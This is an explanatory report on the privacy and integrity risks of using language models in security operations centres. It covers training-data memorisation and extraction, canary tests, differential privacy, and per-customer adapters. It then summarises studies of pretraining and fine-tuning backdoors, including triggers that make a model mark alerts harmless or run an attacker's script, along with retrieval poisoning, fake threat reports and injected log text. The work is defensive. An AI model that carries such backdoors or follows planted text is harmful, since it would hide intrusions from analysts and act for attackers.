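*Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) uses 70,951 vulnerability-scan records held by the incident response team of Brazil's national research network. The records contain server names, internet and hardware addresses, asset names and operating systems, which together map the internal networks of universities and federal bodies. Brazilian privacy law prevented the researchers from releasing the records, so they built a synthetic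 copy with the same structure.

Tickets add details that analysts wrote down, such as the names of staff they phoned and passwords they found in commands. Verdicts also show which activity the SOC routinely dismisses. If analysts always close alerts about large transfers from the clinic's backup server, the tuned model learns to close them too, and anyone who can query it could discover this by varying their queries. Redaction can't remove that information without removing what the SOC wants the model to learn.

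### How a model comes to retain text

During fine-tuning, software adjusts the weights to make each token of the desired answer more probable. It does so by reducing the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the input, such as an alert, and *y* is the answer, such as a ticket summary. The model can predict much of an answer from the input or from the general patterns of English. It can't predict an arbitrary extension number in this way, so it can reduce the loss there only by associating the number with the words around it. This is memorisation.

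In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether a model memorises a secret less when its input already shows it. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to classify bank customers' questions, and planted 64 invented customers whose four-digit codes the model had to include in its answers. When the input showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could barely recall it once the researchers hid it, even after 64 appearances. When the input never showed the code, the model ranked the typical code first among the 10,000 possible codes after 16 appearances.

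A model trained to summarise alerts mostly learns to copy details that appear in the alert, such as a server name. It is more likely to memorise facts that appear only in the summary, such as "confirmed with the finance manager on extension 4417". Analysts' free-text notes contain many such facts.

A fine-tuned model can leak text that appeared only in the inputs of its training examples. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records containing patient names that were irrelevant to the task. They then prompted the models with the text that had preceded each name. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters produced 4,626 different names from the dataset, up from 1,528 before fine-tuning. The earlier matches include common names that any German-language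 model might guess, so the increase better measures the harm from training.

### Extraction and membership inference

Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, distinguish between extraction, which recovers text from the training data, and membership inference, which determines whether a known record was in it. An attacker needs only to send prompts and read the answers to attempt extraction, though it works better if they know the text that came before the secret. Membership inference requires the record itself and usually some measure of the probability the model assigns to each token.

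Carlini and colleagues introduced the canary test in 2019, and in 2021 extracted about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues used prompts that made ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour and output training text, which showed that training a model for conversation did not prevent extraction. Fine-tuning data may be at greater risk than the general text in those studies, because models tend to retain recent examples best and fine-tuning comes last.

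In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B on threat reports, then prompted them with passages from which they had removed the sensitive details. The models revealed 12–14% of the IP and email addresses, 15–22% of the domain names, and 18–21% of the port numbers and software versions. A model can output a common port such as 80 without having memorised it from a report, so the address figures are better evidence of memorisation. The researchers trained for 14 passes over the data, while many projects use about three, so a SOC model trained for fewer passes would probably leak less.

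*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's fine-tuning data. The attack compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the original model's over many short stretches of the record. Each stretch where the fine-tuned model has the lower loss counts as a vote that the record was in the training data. Across eleven datasets, none from a SOC, the attack found 14.6% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of others.

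How useful that result is to an attacker depends on how well they can already guess which records were in the training data. If 500 of 1,000 candidate records were in it, the attack would correctly identify 73 and wrongly flag five. If only ten were, it would correctly identify one or two and wrongly flag about ten. An intruder could still use the attack to check for a phishing email they had sent, since finding it in the training data would suggest that the SOC had caught it. The attack requires the loss for each token, which the model server vLLM can return, so a SOC should turn that option off for anyone who doesn't need it.

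### The canary test

A SOC can measure memorisation before it puts a tuned model into service. It invents a secret, such as a random six-digit maintenance code for a server that does not exist, and adds it to some training records. After training, it gives the model the sentence that leads up to the code and calculates how probable the model finds each of the million possible codes. It then ranks them from most to least probable. If *Y* is the set of candidates and *r* is the rank of the true code,

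$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |Y| - \log_2 r$$

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits, and an attacker who guessed in the model's order would need 1,000 attempts instead of up to a million. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses. A code that wasn't in the training data ranks around the middle on average, which gives about 1 bit.

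Exposure measures how highly the code ranks among the candidates, not the probability that the model will reveal it in conversation. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that even a code that ranks first may not appear in the model's ordinary output, and they measure recovery separately. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates (about 13.3 bits for 10,000 and 6.7 bits for 101), so results from tests with different numbers of candidates are not directly comparable.

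A low exposure score can result from how the SOC ran the test. In the bank experiment, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum of 13.3 when the researchers added canaries that appeared more often. The codes' position in training also mattered. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), codes that appeared eight times scored 3.7 bits if they came early and 13.3 if they came late. With a rate that fell during training, the early ones scored 8.8 and the late ones 1.3. A SOC should therefore plant canaries at several positions and repetition counts, and include some that appear only in the answer. Low exposure in all of these is reasonable evidence that the model has not memorised records resembling the canaries, but weak evidence about other records. Canaries can also reveal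 leaks between customers, but that requires a different test.

### What raises memorisation

Repeating a secret in the training data usually makes a model more likely to memorise it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a smaller model to rewrite emails, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of about 4 bits, and most codes that appeared 16 times reached the maximum. The effect was weaker in the real hospital records that Szep and colleagues used, where the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it. SOC logs can repeat a secret far more than 16 times, as with the nightly script that logs a password.

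Model size also has a mixed effect. Smith and colleagues report that larger models memorise more of their original training data. In the hospital study, larger models reproduced more names, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase that number in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

Kapelinski and Kreutz's measurements are the closest to SOC fine-tuning. They planted 20 canaries (invented addresses and server names), ten times each, among 3,000 synthetic scan records, and trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for three passes over the data. They then scored each canary against 100 similar strings. Without protection, mean exposure ranged from 3.5 to 5.0 bits, where 5.0 bits corresponds to ranking about third out of 101. In three of the four models, realistic names, such as those of internal servers, leaked more than addresses reserved for documentation. They suggest that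 realistic names combine rarer tokens, and that the documentation addresses had already appeared in the models' original training data.

Exposure fell to between 1.2 and 3.2 bits when the researchers compressed the model's weights and processed 32 records per weight update instead of four, which cut the number of updates from about 2,400 to 300. Stopping the unprotected training after 300 updates reduced exposure by the same amount on average. The researchers attribute the fall to the smaller number of updates. But at four records per update, the shortened training covered only about 1,200 of the 3,200 records, so the model also saw each canary far less often. The experiment can't separate these two causes, though both are reasons to train for no longer than necessary.

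Shorter training may make a model less accurate. Canale's second training pass greatly reduced the number of missed attacks, but he did not measure how much more the model memorised. Kapelinski and Kreutz measured both accuracy and memorisation. Their best model classified 30% of vulnerabilities by severity correctly, while always answering "medium" would have scored 33%. They used severity only as a test task, since scanners already supply it. Still, a SOC that trains a small model on its confidential scans could end up with a model that leaks data and isn't useful.

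### Removing secrets and duplicates

The consistent pseudonyms that protect prompts also work on training data. When Kapelinski and Kreutz replaced every structured identifier with a keyed-hash label before training, exposure of the original strings fell by 40–61%, to between 1.3 and 2.6 bits. Exposure of the labels stayed close to the level expected by chance, so the models had not memorised the substitutes instead, and accuracy hardly changed. This is the best-supported control for SOC records, but the study did not measure exposure of identifiers in free-text descriptions. A SOC can leave analysts' notes out of training, but the model will then not learn from the reasoning in them.

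Removing duplicates discards information about how common an alert is, which analysts use in triage, so the SOC can keep one example of each recurring alert and add a count. It can't sensibly remove every repeated detail, because common ports and software versions appear in many unrelated incidents. Whoever cleans the data should also look for malicious training examples, which need different checks.

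### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. At ε = 2, including a record can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 times. This is a weak formal guarantee, although actual leakage is often much lower. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps each example's influence on an update and adds random noise.

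The guarantee covers one record, but a server's name may appear in hundreds. If a secret occurs in *k* records, its effective epsilon can be *k* times as large. Each canary in the scan experiment appeared ten times, so a stated epsilon of 2 became 20 for the canary as a whole, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. To protect a server or a customer, a SOC has to define the guarantee for all of their records together, which requires more noise.

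Kapelinski and Kreutz found that adding differential privacy to their shorter training did not significantly reduce exposure further, at either ε = 8 or ε = 2. Exposure in some of their models was already near chance, so it could not fall much further. In the hospital study, Szep and colleagues compared four methods. Differential privacy reduced one measure of name recovery the most, by more than 60%, but training was unstable and the models sometimes repeated themselves. Training the finished model to prefer text with the names masked gave more consistent results and took less computing.

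Differentially private original training, which a supplier may also advertise, does not protect the data a SOC later uses to fine-tune the model. VaultGemma, a Google model trained this way, had a mean exposure of 3.6 bits in the scan experiment, about the same as an ordinary model of its size.

### A separate adapter for each customer

A managed SOC can avoid mixing customers' data in one set of weights by training an adapter for each customer. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves an original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains only two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, so that *W′* = *W* + *AB*. The adapter that Garware and Zisad trained takes up about 50 MB, compared with 2.2 GB for the full model, so 40 such adapters would need about 2 GB.

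*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses separate adapters for groups of data with different access rules, and loads an adapter only for users who may see the data behind it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) goes further by training some adapters on raw data and others on masked or differentially private data, and choosing between them for each request. Systems such as *SEQR* (2025) choose an adapter by how strongly it responds to the input. This suits choosing between skills but not between customers, because an alert that resembles the law firm's past cases could activate the law firm's adapter while an analyst is working for the clinic. The SOC's software should choose the adapter based on the customer account attached to the alert.

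Serving many adapters is practical, since *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes systems that run thousands on one shared base model, though their shared caches can also cause leaks. Maintaining adapters is harder because the SOC has to train, test and update each one, and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this work grows with the number of roles. Small customers also have too few examples. Dividing Canale's 1,208 alerts among 40 customers would leave about 30 each, and most customers would have no examples of the rarer attacks.

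An adapter still memorises its own customer's data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested membership inference against adapters, with full access to the adapter files and the public base model. The best results reached an AUC of 0.775, meaning a 77.5% chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing would give 50%. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduced the risk without much loss of quality. Differential privacy did not preserve quality as well. A SOC should protect an adapter file as carefully as the tickets it was trained on, and shouldn't send it to other organisations as if it were ordinary software.

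### Deletion when a customer leaves

If each customer has a separate adapter, the SOC can delete a departing customer's adapter, its backups and the training file. If the SOC trained one model on everyone's data, the dependable method is to retrain from the original model without that customer's data. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation, in which different adapter layers are trained on successive slices of the data. After a deletion request, the SOC switches off the layers that the affected slice influenced, but it also loses what those layers learned from other customers.

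Data that a model has learned can remain recoverable after further training on new data. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models pairs of names and email addresses, then trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer pairs. They then had each model guess addresses and trained it on the guesses it found most probable. Recall rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models, although the researchers supplied no real addresses at this stage. In a controlled comparison, the same training on guesses raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had previously seen the pairs, but did not raise it in a model that had never seen them.

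The attack requires a copy of the weights. It was much less effective on random strings, and after a procedure designed to remove specific data from the model. A departed customer's random passwords are therefore safer than staff usernames that follow a pattern, but a SOC should not promise a customer that either will become harder to recover over time.

### Retrieval as an alternative

A SOC can also retrieve past cases when needed instead of training the model on them. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) describes Xpert, which uses similar past tickets to help a model write log queries. For the clinic's alert, the SOC's software could find three earlier login attacks on the clinic, check that the analyst is allowed to see them and add them to the context window.

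| Task or risk | One model trained on all customers | One adapter per customer | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one record | Retrain without it | Retrain that customer's adapter | Delete the record and its index entry |
| Delete a customer | Retrain without them | Delete the adapter and its copies | Delete the customer's store |
| Check access | Only to the whole model | When the adapter loads | Before each record enters the context window |
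| Add a new type of attack | Collect examples and retrain | Collect examples and retrain | Add a case |
| Data in each request | The alert | The alert | The alert and past cases |
| If access control fails | Memorised fragments from any customer | Memorised fragments from one customer | Complete records |

The last two rows show disadvantages of retrieval. A hosted model's provider receives past cases along with the alert, and a faulty access check discloses whole tickets, where a trained model might reveal only fragments. However, the SOC can find and fix a faulty check, and its logs will show which records the software returned, whereas it has no comparable record of what a model's weights may have revealed. Retrieval should be the default for facts about a customer, such as backup schedules and past incidents, because they change often and the SOC may have to delete them.

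### When training is defensible

Training is easiest to justify when everyone who can query the model or read its output is already allowed to see every record in the training data. A company's own SOC can meet this condition if all its analysts share one case archive. If a managed SOC trains one model on several customers' data and uses it to write their reports, it doesn't meet the condition, because a detail from a law firm's tickets could appear in a clinic's report.

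The SOC also needs evidence that training is worth the risk. It should first use its own alerts to test a strong general model with retrieval, then show that the tuned model does better, including on attack types left out of training. If it trains through an outside provider, it has to accept that the provider stores the training file and the resulting model, even if the provider promises not to train on customers' prompts.

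Before training, the SOC should replace structured identifiers with pseudonyms, remove duplicates and leave out free-text notes unless someone has reviewed them. It should use the fewest training passes that reach the accuracy it needs, then run the canary test on the finished model. It must keep the original model and the training procedure so it can retrain when it has to delete a record.

The managed SOC with 40 customers can train models in two ways that meet these conditions. It can train one shared model on public and synthetic logs to teach it the SOC's labels and report format, and it can train a separate adapter for a customer with thousands of closed alerts and a contract that permits training. The clinic probably has too few alerts for an adapter to learn much, so the SOC should keep the clinic's cases in a separate store and retrieve them when needed.

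## Checking training examples, threat reports and knowledge bases

Pseudonyms and deduplication remove secrets from a SOC's training data and case stores, but not false information. A fake threat report or a wrong verdict with no confidential details can still change how the model judges an alert months later.

### Where an attacker can plant false content

False information can reach a SOC's model through the base model's training data, the SOC's own labelled examples and the documents the model retrieves. Those documents include threat reports, closed tickets, playbooks (written procedures for handling an incident) and indicator feeds, which list addresses, domains and files linked to attacks.

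| Place | What the attacker must be able to write | How long the effect lasts | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | Web text that the model's maker later collects, or a tampered copy of the model file | Until the SOC changes models | Often not at all until a particular input arrives |
| SOC's labelled examples | Activity that analysts will label wrongly, or the labels themselves through a stolen or insider account | Until the SOC retrains without those examples | Missed attacks of one kind, with normal accuracy on the rest |
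| Retrieved documents | A public report or feed entry that the SOC collects, or an internal document if the attacker has access | Until the SOC deletes the document and any summaries based on it | Wrong answers on one subject, traceable if the system records its sources |

Retrieved documents are the easiest of these for attackers to reach, because anyone can publish a blog post, but they are also the easiest to repair. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a poisoned document persists in the search index, while a supplier compromise can persist through the supplier's update channel.

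A false statement in the style of an ordinary report is enough to poison the model's data. Unlike prompt injection, it does not need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it.

### Backdoors in the base model

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. In a SOC, the trigger could be an odd string that an attacker types into a username field, and the model could respond with a verdict of "harmless". Ordinary accuracy tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

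Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

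The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

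This does not show that 250 documents could steer a SOC's triage. Gibberish is a crude response that ignores everything before the trigger, and the SOC's software can pass any alert with an unreadable answer to an analyst. A useful false verdict has to follow the SOC's output format, sound plausible and survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not give their pretrained models that later training, and they leave open whether complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

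### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Two later studies do not repeat this design, but they test steps that it left out. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public web comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that model makers use to select good text. The probability that an attempt succeeds is therefore

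$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. Some model makers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, which are closer to what an attacker would use against a SOC.

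Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through every stage of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands. The attack succeeded on a prompt if the agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's script in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

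The most effective poison looked like ordinary documentation, such as a software change note that mentioned both the path and the command. Fake conversations, in which an assistant responded to the trigger, achieved only 3.2% with the same model and trigger. A filter that removes text resembling chat transcripts would therefore miss the stronger attack.

The 0.1% used in that attack amounted to about 500,000 documents. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at that dose and 1.4% with 2,500 documents, though the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need roughly 385 million attempts to place 500,000 documents through comments alone. An attacker with their own websites might need fewer.

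Findings on model size conflict. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, and found that later training on clean conversations removed more of the bias from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. One possible explanation is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so later training can correct it, whereas a triggered response never comes up in clean data. Neither group tested this, and all the models were far smaller than the best hosted ones.

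A SOC can't inspect the data used to train a base model. It can avoid model files from anyone but the maker and check that each file's checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) matches the published one. The checksum comparison detects a tampered copy but not poison in the original. Hu and colleagues consider checks on the agent's actions more practical than filtering training data, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

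### Poisoned labels in the SOC's own examples

Fine-tuning sets are small, so each example has more influence. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that putting a backdoor in an adapter took 23 poisoned examples for the attack to work at least 90% of the time with a base model of 1.5 billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters it took only 15, or 2.7% of the training set, although that figure comes from three training runs. The backdoor was no easier to detect from accuracy on clean inputs in the larger model than in the smaller one.

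If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, as Souly and colleagues found, 15 bad labels that share a trigger could be enough to create a reliable blind spot in a model trained on 1,000 closed alerts. Honest analysts probably make more mistakes than that, but their mistakes do not usually share a trigger, so they make the model less accurate in general. A check of overall label accuracy would not distinguish the two cases. The SOC should look for unusual strings, addresses or account names that appear almost only in alerts with one verdict.

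To plant labels directly, an attacker needs an analyst's account or a job at the SOC or its labelling contractor. The SOC can limit this by recording who set each label and, for the riskiest alert types, training only on verdicts that a second person has confirmed. An outsider without this access can still influence labels by choosing what the analysts see.

### Retrieval poisoning

Retrieval software finds the best matches by converting the question and each stored text into lists of numbers and comparing them. To change an answer, a planted text must rank among those matches, and the model must then accept what it says:

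$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced attacks designed to meet both conditions. When five texts were planted for each target question in a database of millions of texts, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The defences tested were insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported that an attack with only one planted text per question outperformed existing attacks. Human review of the documents may not help much. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes an attack whose documents looked identical to harmless ones but misled models in 88% of preliminary tests and 67% of tests on a real application.

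None of these three attacks targeted a SOC, and each assumes that the attacker knows the question in advance. That is a strong assumption in general use, but SOC analysts ask predictable questions. An attacker who registers a new domain knows that an analyst may soon ask about it and that nobody else has written about it yet, so a single planted page can be the best match in the knowledge base.

### False threat intelligence

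Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AuthRank* by writing a fictional blog post in which a security company investigated a suspicious domain and found it to be a harmless update server. The post advised readers to suppress alerts about the domain. When they asked a model about the domain, it cited the post's claims and answered that the domain was benign.

Their defence scores each document's credibility. A model compares pairs of documents and treats the later one as citing the earlier one if it continues the same discussion. The software then applies PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which scores a document higher when high-scoring documents cite it. The software also lowers the scores of old documents and adds credit for authors with a good record. For each question, it retrieves twice as many passages as the model needs and keeps the more credible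 half. With these scores, the model answered that it was unknown whether the domain was malicious, which would prompt an analyst to investigate.

In five further tests, each with ten fake passages about a known hacking group, the model answered correctly in four and declined to answer in the fifth, where the search had returned only fake passages. On a poisoned general-knowledge dataset, using the scores improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases.

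These are small demonstrations, with about 300 excerpts of threat intelligence, and the attacker did not know about the scoring. A patient attacker could build credibility first, for example with several blogs that support one another. The method also gives a low score to a true report from an unknown researcher, even though that report may be the first warning of a new attack. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how often it occurs.

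An attacker can also do harm without changing any conclusion. In *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025) attacked a tool that explains intrusions on networks of connected devices. They swapped words for near-synonyms in its stored descriptions of attacks. In one description, five substitutions turned a scan of "ports" into a scan of "interfaces". ChatGPT-5 Thinking still described the traffic, but it linked the evidence less clearly to port scanning and left out a tool made to detect such scans. The average score the researchers gave its answers fell from 9.73 to 8.69 out of 10 on one dataset and from 9.67 to 8.43 on another.

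The damage was limited partly because a separate classifier had already identified the attack for the model. A SOC can do the same by using its detection rules to name the alert and retrieved text only to explain it. The attack also required write access to the knowledge base, which an outsider would not normally have. The researchers knew which answers came from the poisoned system when they scored them, and scores from eight language models fell by less.

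Retrieved intelligence can mislead a model even without an attack. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists outdated advisories that contradict newer ones, unrelated weaknesses that appear in the same report, and addresses that several attackers have used at different times. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, but the SOC needs to find the document that caused it either way.

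### How closed alerts become bad precedents

Suppose an attacker wants the managed SOC to overlook password guessing at the clinic. They cause a small burst of failed logins twice each working day for six weeks and never get in. Each burst raises an alert. The analysts investigate the first few alerts properly, find no successful login and close them as harmless, but by the third week they close each new alert in seconds.

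The SOC now has 60 new closed cases in the clinic's store, alongside three older cases of real login attacks. When the attacker returns with a stolen password, the burst ends in a successful login. The software retrieves the five most similar past cases, all of them recent closures that involve the same server, hosting company and kind of activity. The model's suggested verdict is another false alarm, a tired analyst agrees, and the SOC saves the mistaken verdict as the 61st closure. If the clinic were large enough to have its own adapter, the closures would also become training labels, so deleting the tickets would no longer undo the damage.

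All of the first 60 closures may be correct, because nobody got in, and a reviewer who checks them individually would approve them all. The mistake is to conclude from them that such bursts are harmless. To catch it, the SOC has to look at the closures together and notice that a rule that used to fire twice a month at the clinic has produced 60 near-identical closures in six weeks.

The example is hypothetical, but SOC designs have contained this loop for years. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020) describes a system that stores alerts analysts have marked as false alarms, uses them to filter later ones, and adds them to training when similar cases multiply. The attacker in the example supplies those similar cases. Analysts also have good reason to expect false alarms. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance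 SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's figures that 90% of emails reported as phishing are harmless and that confirming this can take an analyst up to 30 minutes. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed verdicts back into detection without creating blind spots that attackers control.

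Microsoft has built part of one into its Security Alert Triage Agent. When an analyst changes the agent's verdict on a reported email, the system records the reason for audit but does not learn from it unless the analyst separately chooses to teach the agent. The analyst can then preview the general "lesson" the agent has drawn from their comment, and the software checks that it is relevant and does not contradict earlier feedback. The agent applies saved lessons to similar emails, and a security administrator can reject them.

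This is much safer than learning from every closure, but the checks do not establish that a lesson is true. An analyst fooled by the attacker could save a lesson that is clear and consistent but wrong. Any analyst with the same permissions as the agent can teach it, but rejecting feedback requires the security administrator role. A SOC that uses the feature should therefore have someone review new lessons every week, starting with those that make the agent close more alerts.

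A SOC can also require stronger evidence before an alert is closed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system in which one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if the retrieved history is complete enough. In one example, it closed an alert after finding seven successful logins to one account from a single internal address, no failures and no link to an attack. In the clinic's case, this rule would make the model check that night's logins for a success before closing the alert, however many similar cases the SOC had closed before.

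The SOC should also change how it retrieves precedents. It can group the 60 near-identical closures into one case with a count, and always include the most similar confirmed attack. The model could then compare the new alert with one group of false alarms and at least one real attack.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source allow-list | Reports from unknown publishers | A trusted publisher that is mistaken or compromised | Misses early warnings from new researchers |
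| Signed and versioned documents | Forged documents and unauthorised edits | False content that the real publisher signed | Many public reports have no signature |
| Second source | A single fake report | Several coordinated fakes, or publishers repeating one report | New threats often have only one source |
| Delayed ingestion | Fakes that someone exposes during the wait | Fakes that nobody exposes | Intelligence arrives late |
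| Held-out attack tests | Updates that make the model miss attacks in the test set | Backdoors with an unknown trigger | Staff must keep the tests current |
| Rollback | Further harm after discovery | Wrong verdicts already given | Storage and detailed records |

Allow-lists and signatures establish where a document came from. They suit playbooks best, because the SOC writes these itself and can require a named colleague to approve each change. For outside reports, they reduce the number of people who can plant malicious content, but the SOC still has to judge whether each report is correct.

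A second source helps only if it is independent. Five news sites that repeat one company's blog post should count as one source. *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009) shows how redundancy helps against ordinary errors. Researchers added random fake reports to a shared collection of firewall logs and predicted which addresses would attack next. With 15% fake reports, the number of correct predictions fell by less than 4%. This is weak evidence about a coordinated attack, because an attacker can make fake reports agree with one another, which random errors rarely do. One false entry on the sharing platform MISP, which Habibzadeh and colleagues say thousands of organisations use, could also reach many of them and look like agreement.

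Waiting and corroboration could delay a SOC's response to a new threat. The SOC can avoid most of this delay by letting a new report from an unconfirmed source raise an alert's priority at once, but not lower it until the waiting period has passed and a second source agrees. Under this rule, the fake post about the update server could not have closed an alert. An attacker could still use false warnings to waste analysts' time or get a legitimate service blocked, so a person should approve any block based on a single new source.

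Held-out tests use recorded or simulated attacks that the SOC keeps out of its training data and case stores. The SOC runs them after every change to the model, the store or the feeds, and withdraws the change if the model misses attacks that it used to catch. For the clinic, the test set should include a login burst that ends in a successful login, and the SOC should run it with the current store of precedents attached. *Facade* (2024), which describes Google's insider-threat detector, includes a harsher test that a SOC can adapt. The researchers copied events from a simulated attack into the training data, labelled as normal, to see whether the detector could still catch the attack. These tests can't rule out a backdoor, because a poisoned model can behave normally on prompts without the trigger, as the agents that Hu and colleagues trained did.

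*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) proposes that a detector which learns continuously should automatically stop updating when its false alarms exceed a threshold, because poisoning that type of detector also makes it misjudge normal traffic. This safeguard would not catch the clinic's attacker, since a model that learns to close more alerts produces fewer false alarms. A triage system should pause learning when it starts closing far more alerts of one type.

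Rollback depends on records that the SOC must keep from the start. For each verdict, it should store the model and adapter versions and the identifiers of the documents in the context window. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method for tracing a wrong answer back to the poisoned texts that caused it, which works only after someone has noticed the error. Once the SOC has identified a false document, it can remove the document, delete any summaries based on it, and reopen every alert that the model helped close while the document was in use. Reopening the alerts matters most because the intruder may still be in the network.

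The managed SOC should start with the rule on reassurance, the records for rollback and the grouping of repeated closures, because they cost little and do not depend on recognising a fake. It should then hold new closures for two weeks before they can serve as precedents, and have a second analyst review any group that grows unusually fast. The two-week period is a judgement, since none of these studies measured the best length, and the attacker in the example worked for longer than that, six weeks. Credibility scoring is worth trying on outside reports, provided that low-scoring ones still reach an analyst.

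## Handling attacker-written text in logs and alerts

Writing into the SOC's logs is easier for an attacker than planting a false threat report and waiting for the SOC to collect it. Anyone who can reach the clinic's remote-access server can add text to its logs by trying to log in, and the SOC's software may copy that text into a model's context window within minutes.

### Why logs carry planted text

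A log entry mixes values that the defender's systems generate with values that a visitor supplies. When someone requests a web page, the server records the time, the sender's internet address and whether the request succeeded. It also records the web address requested and the user agent (text that identifies the visitor's software), and the visitor can write almost anything in both. The same applies to usernames in login attempts, domain names in DNS queries (which look up the internet address behind a name) and email headers. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) gives another example, the names of files in cloud storage, which the provider copies word for word into its logs.

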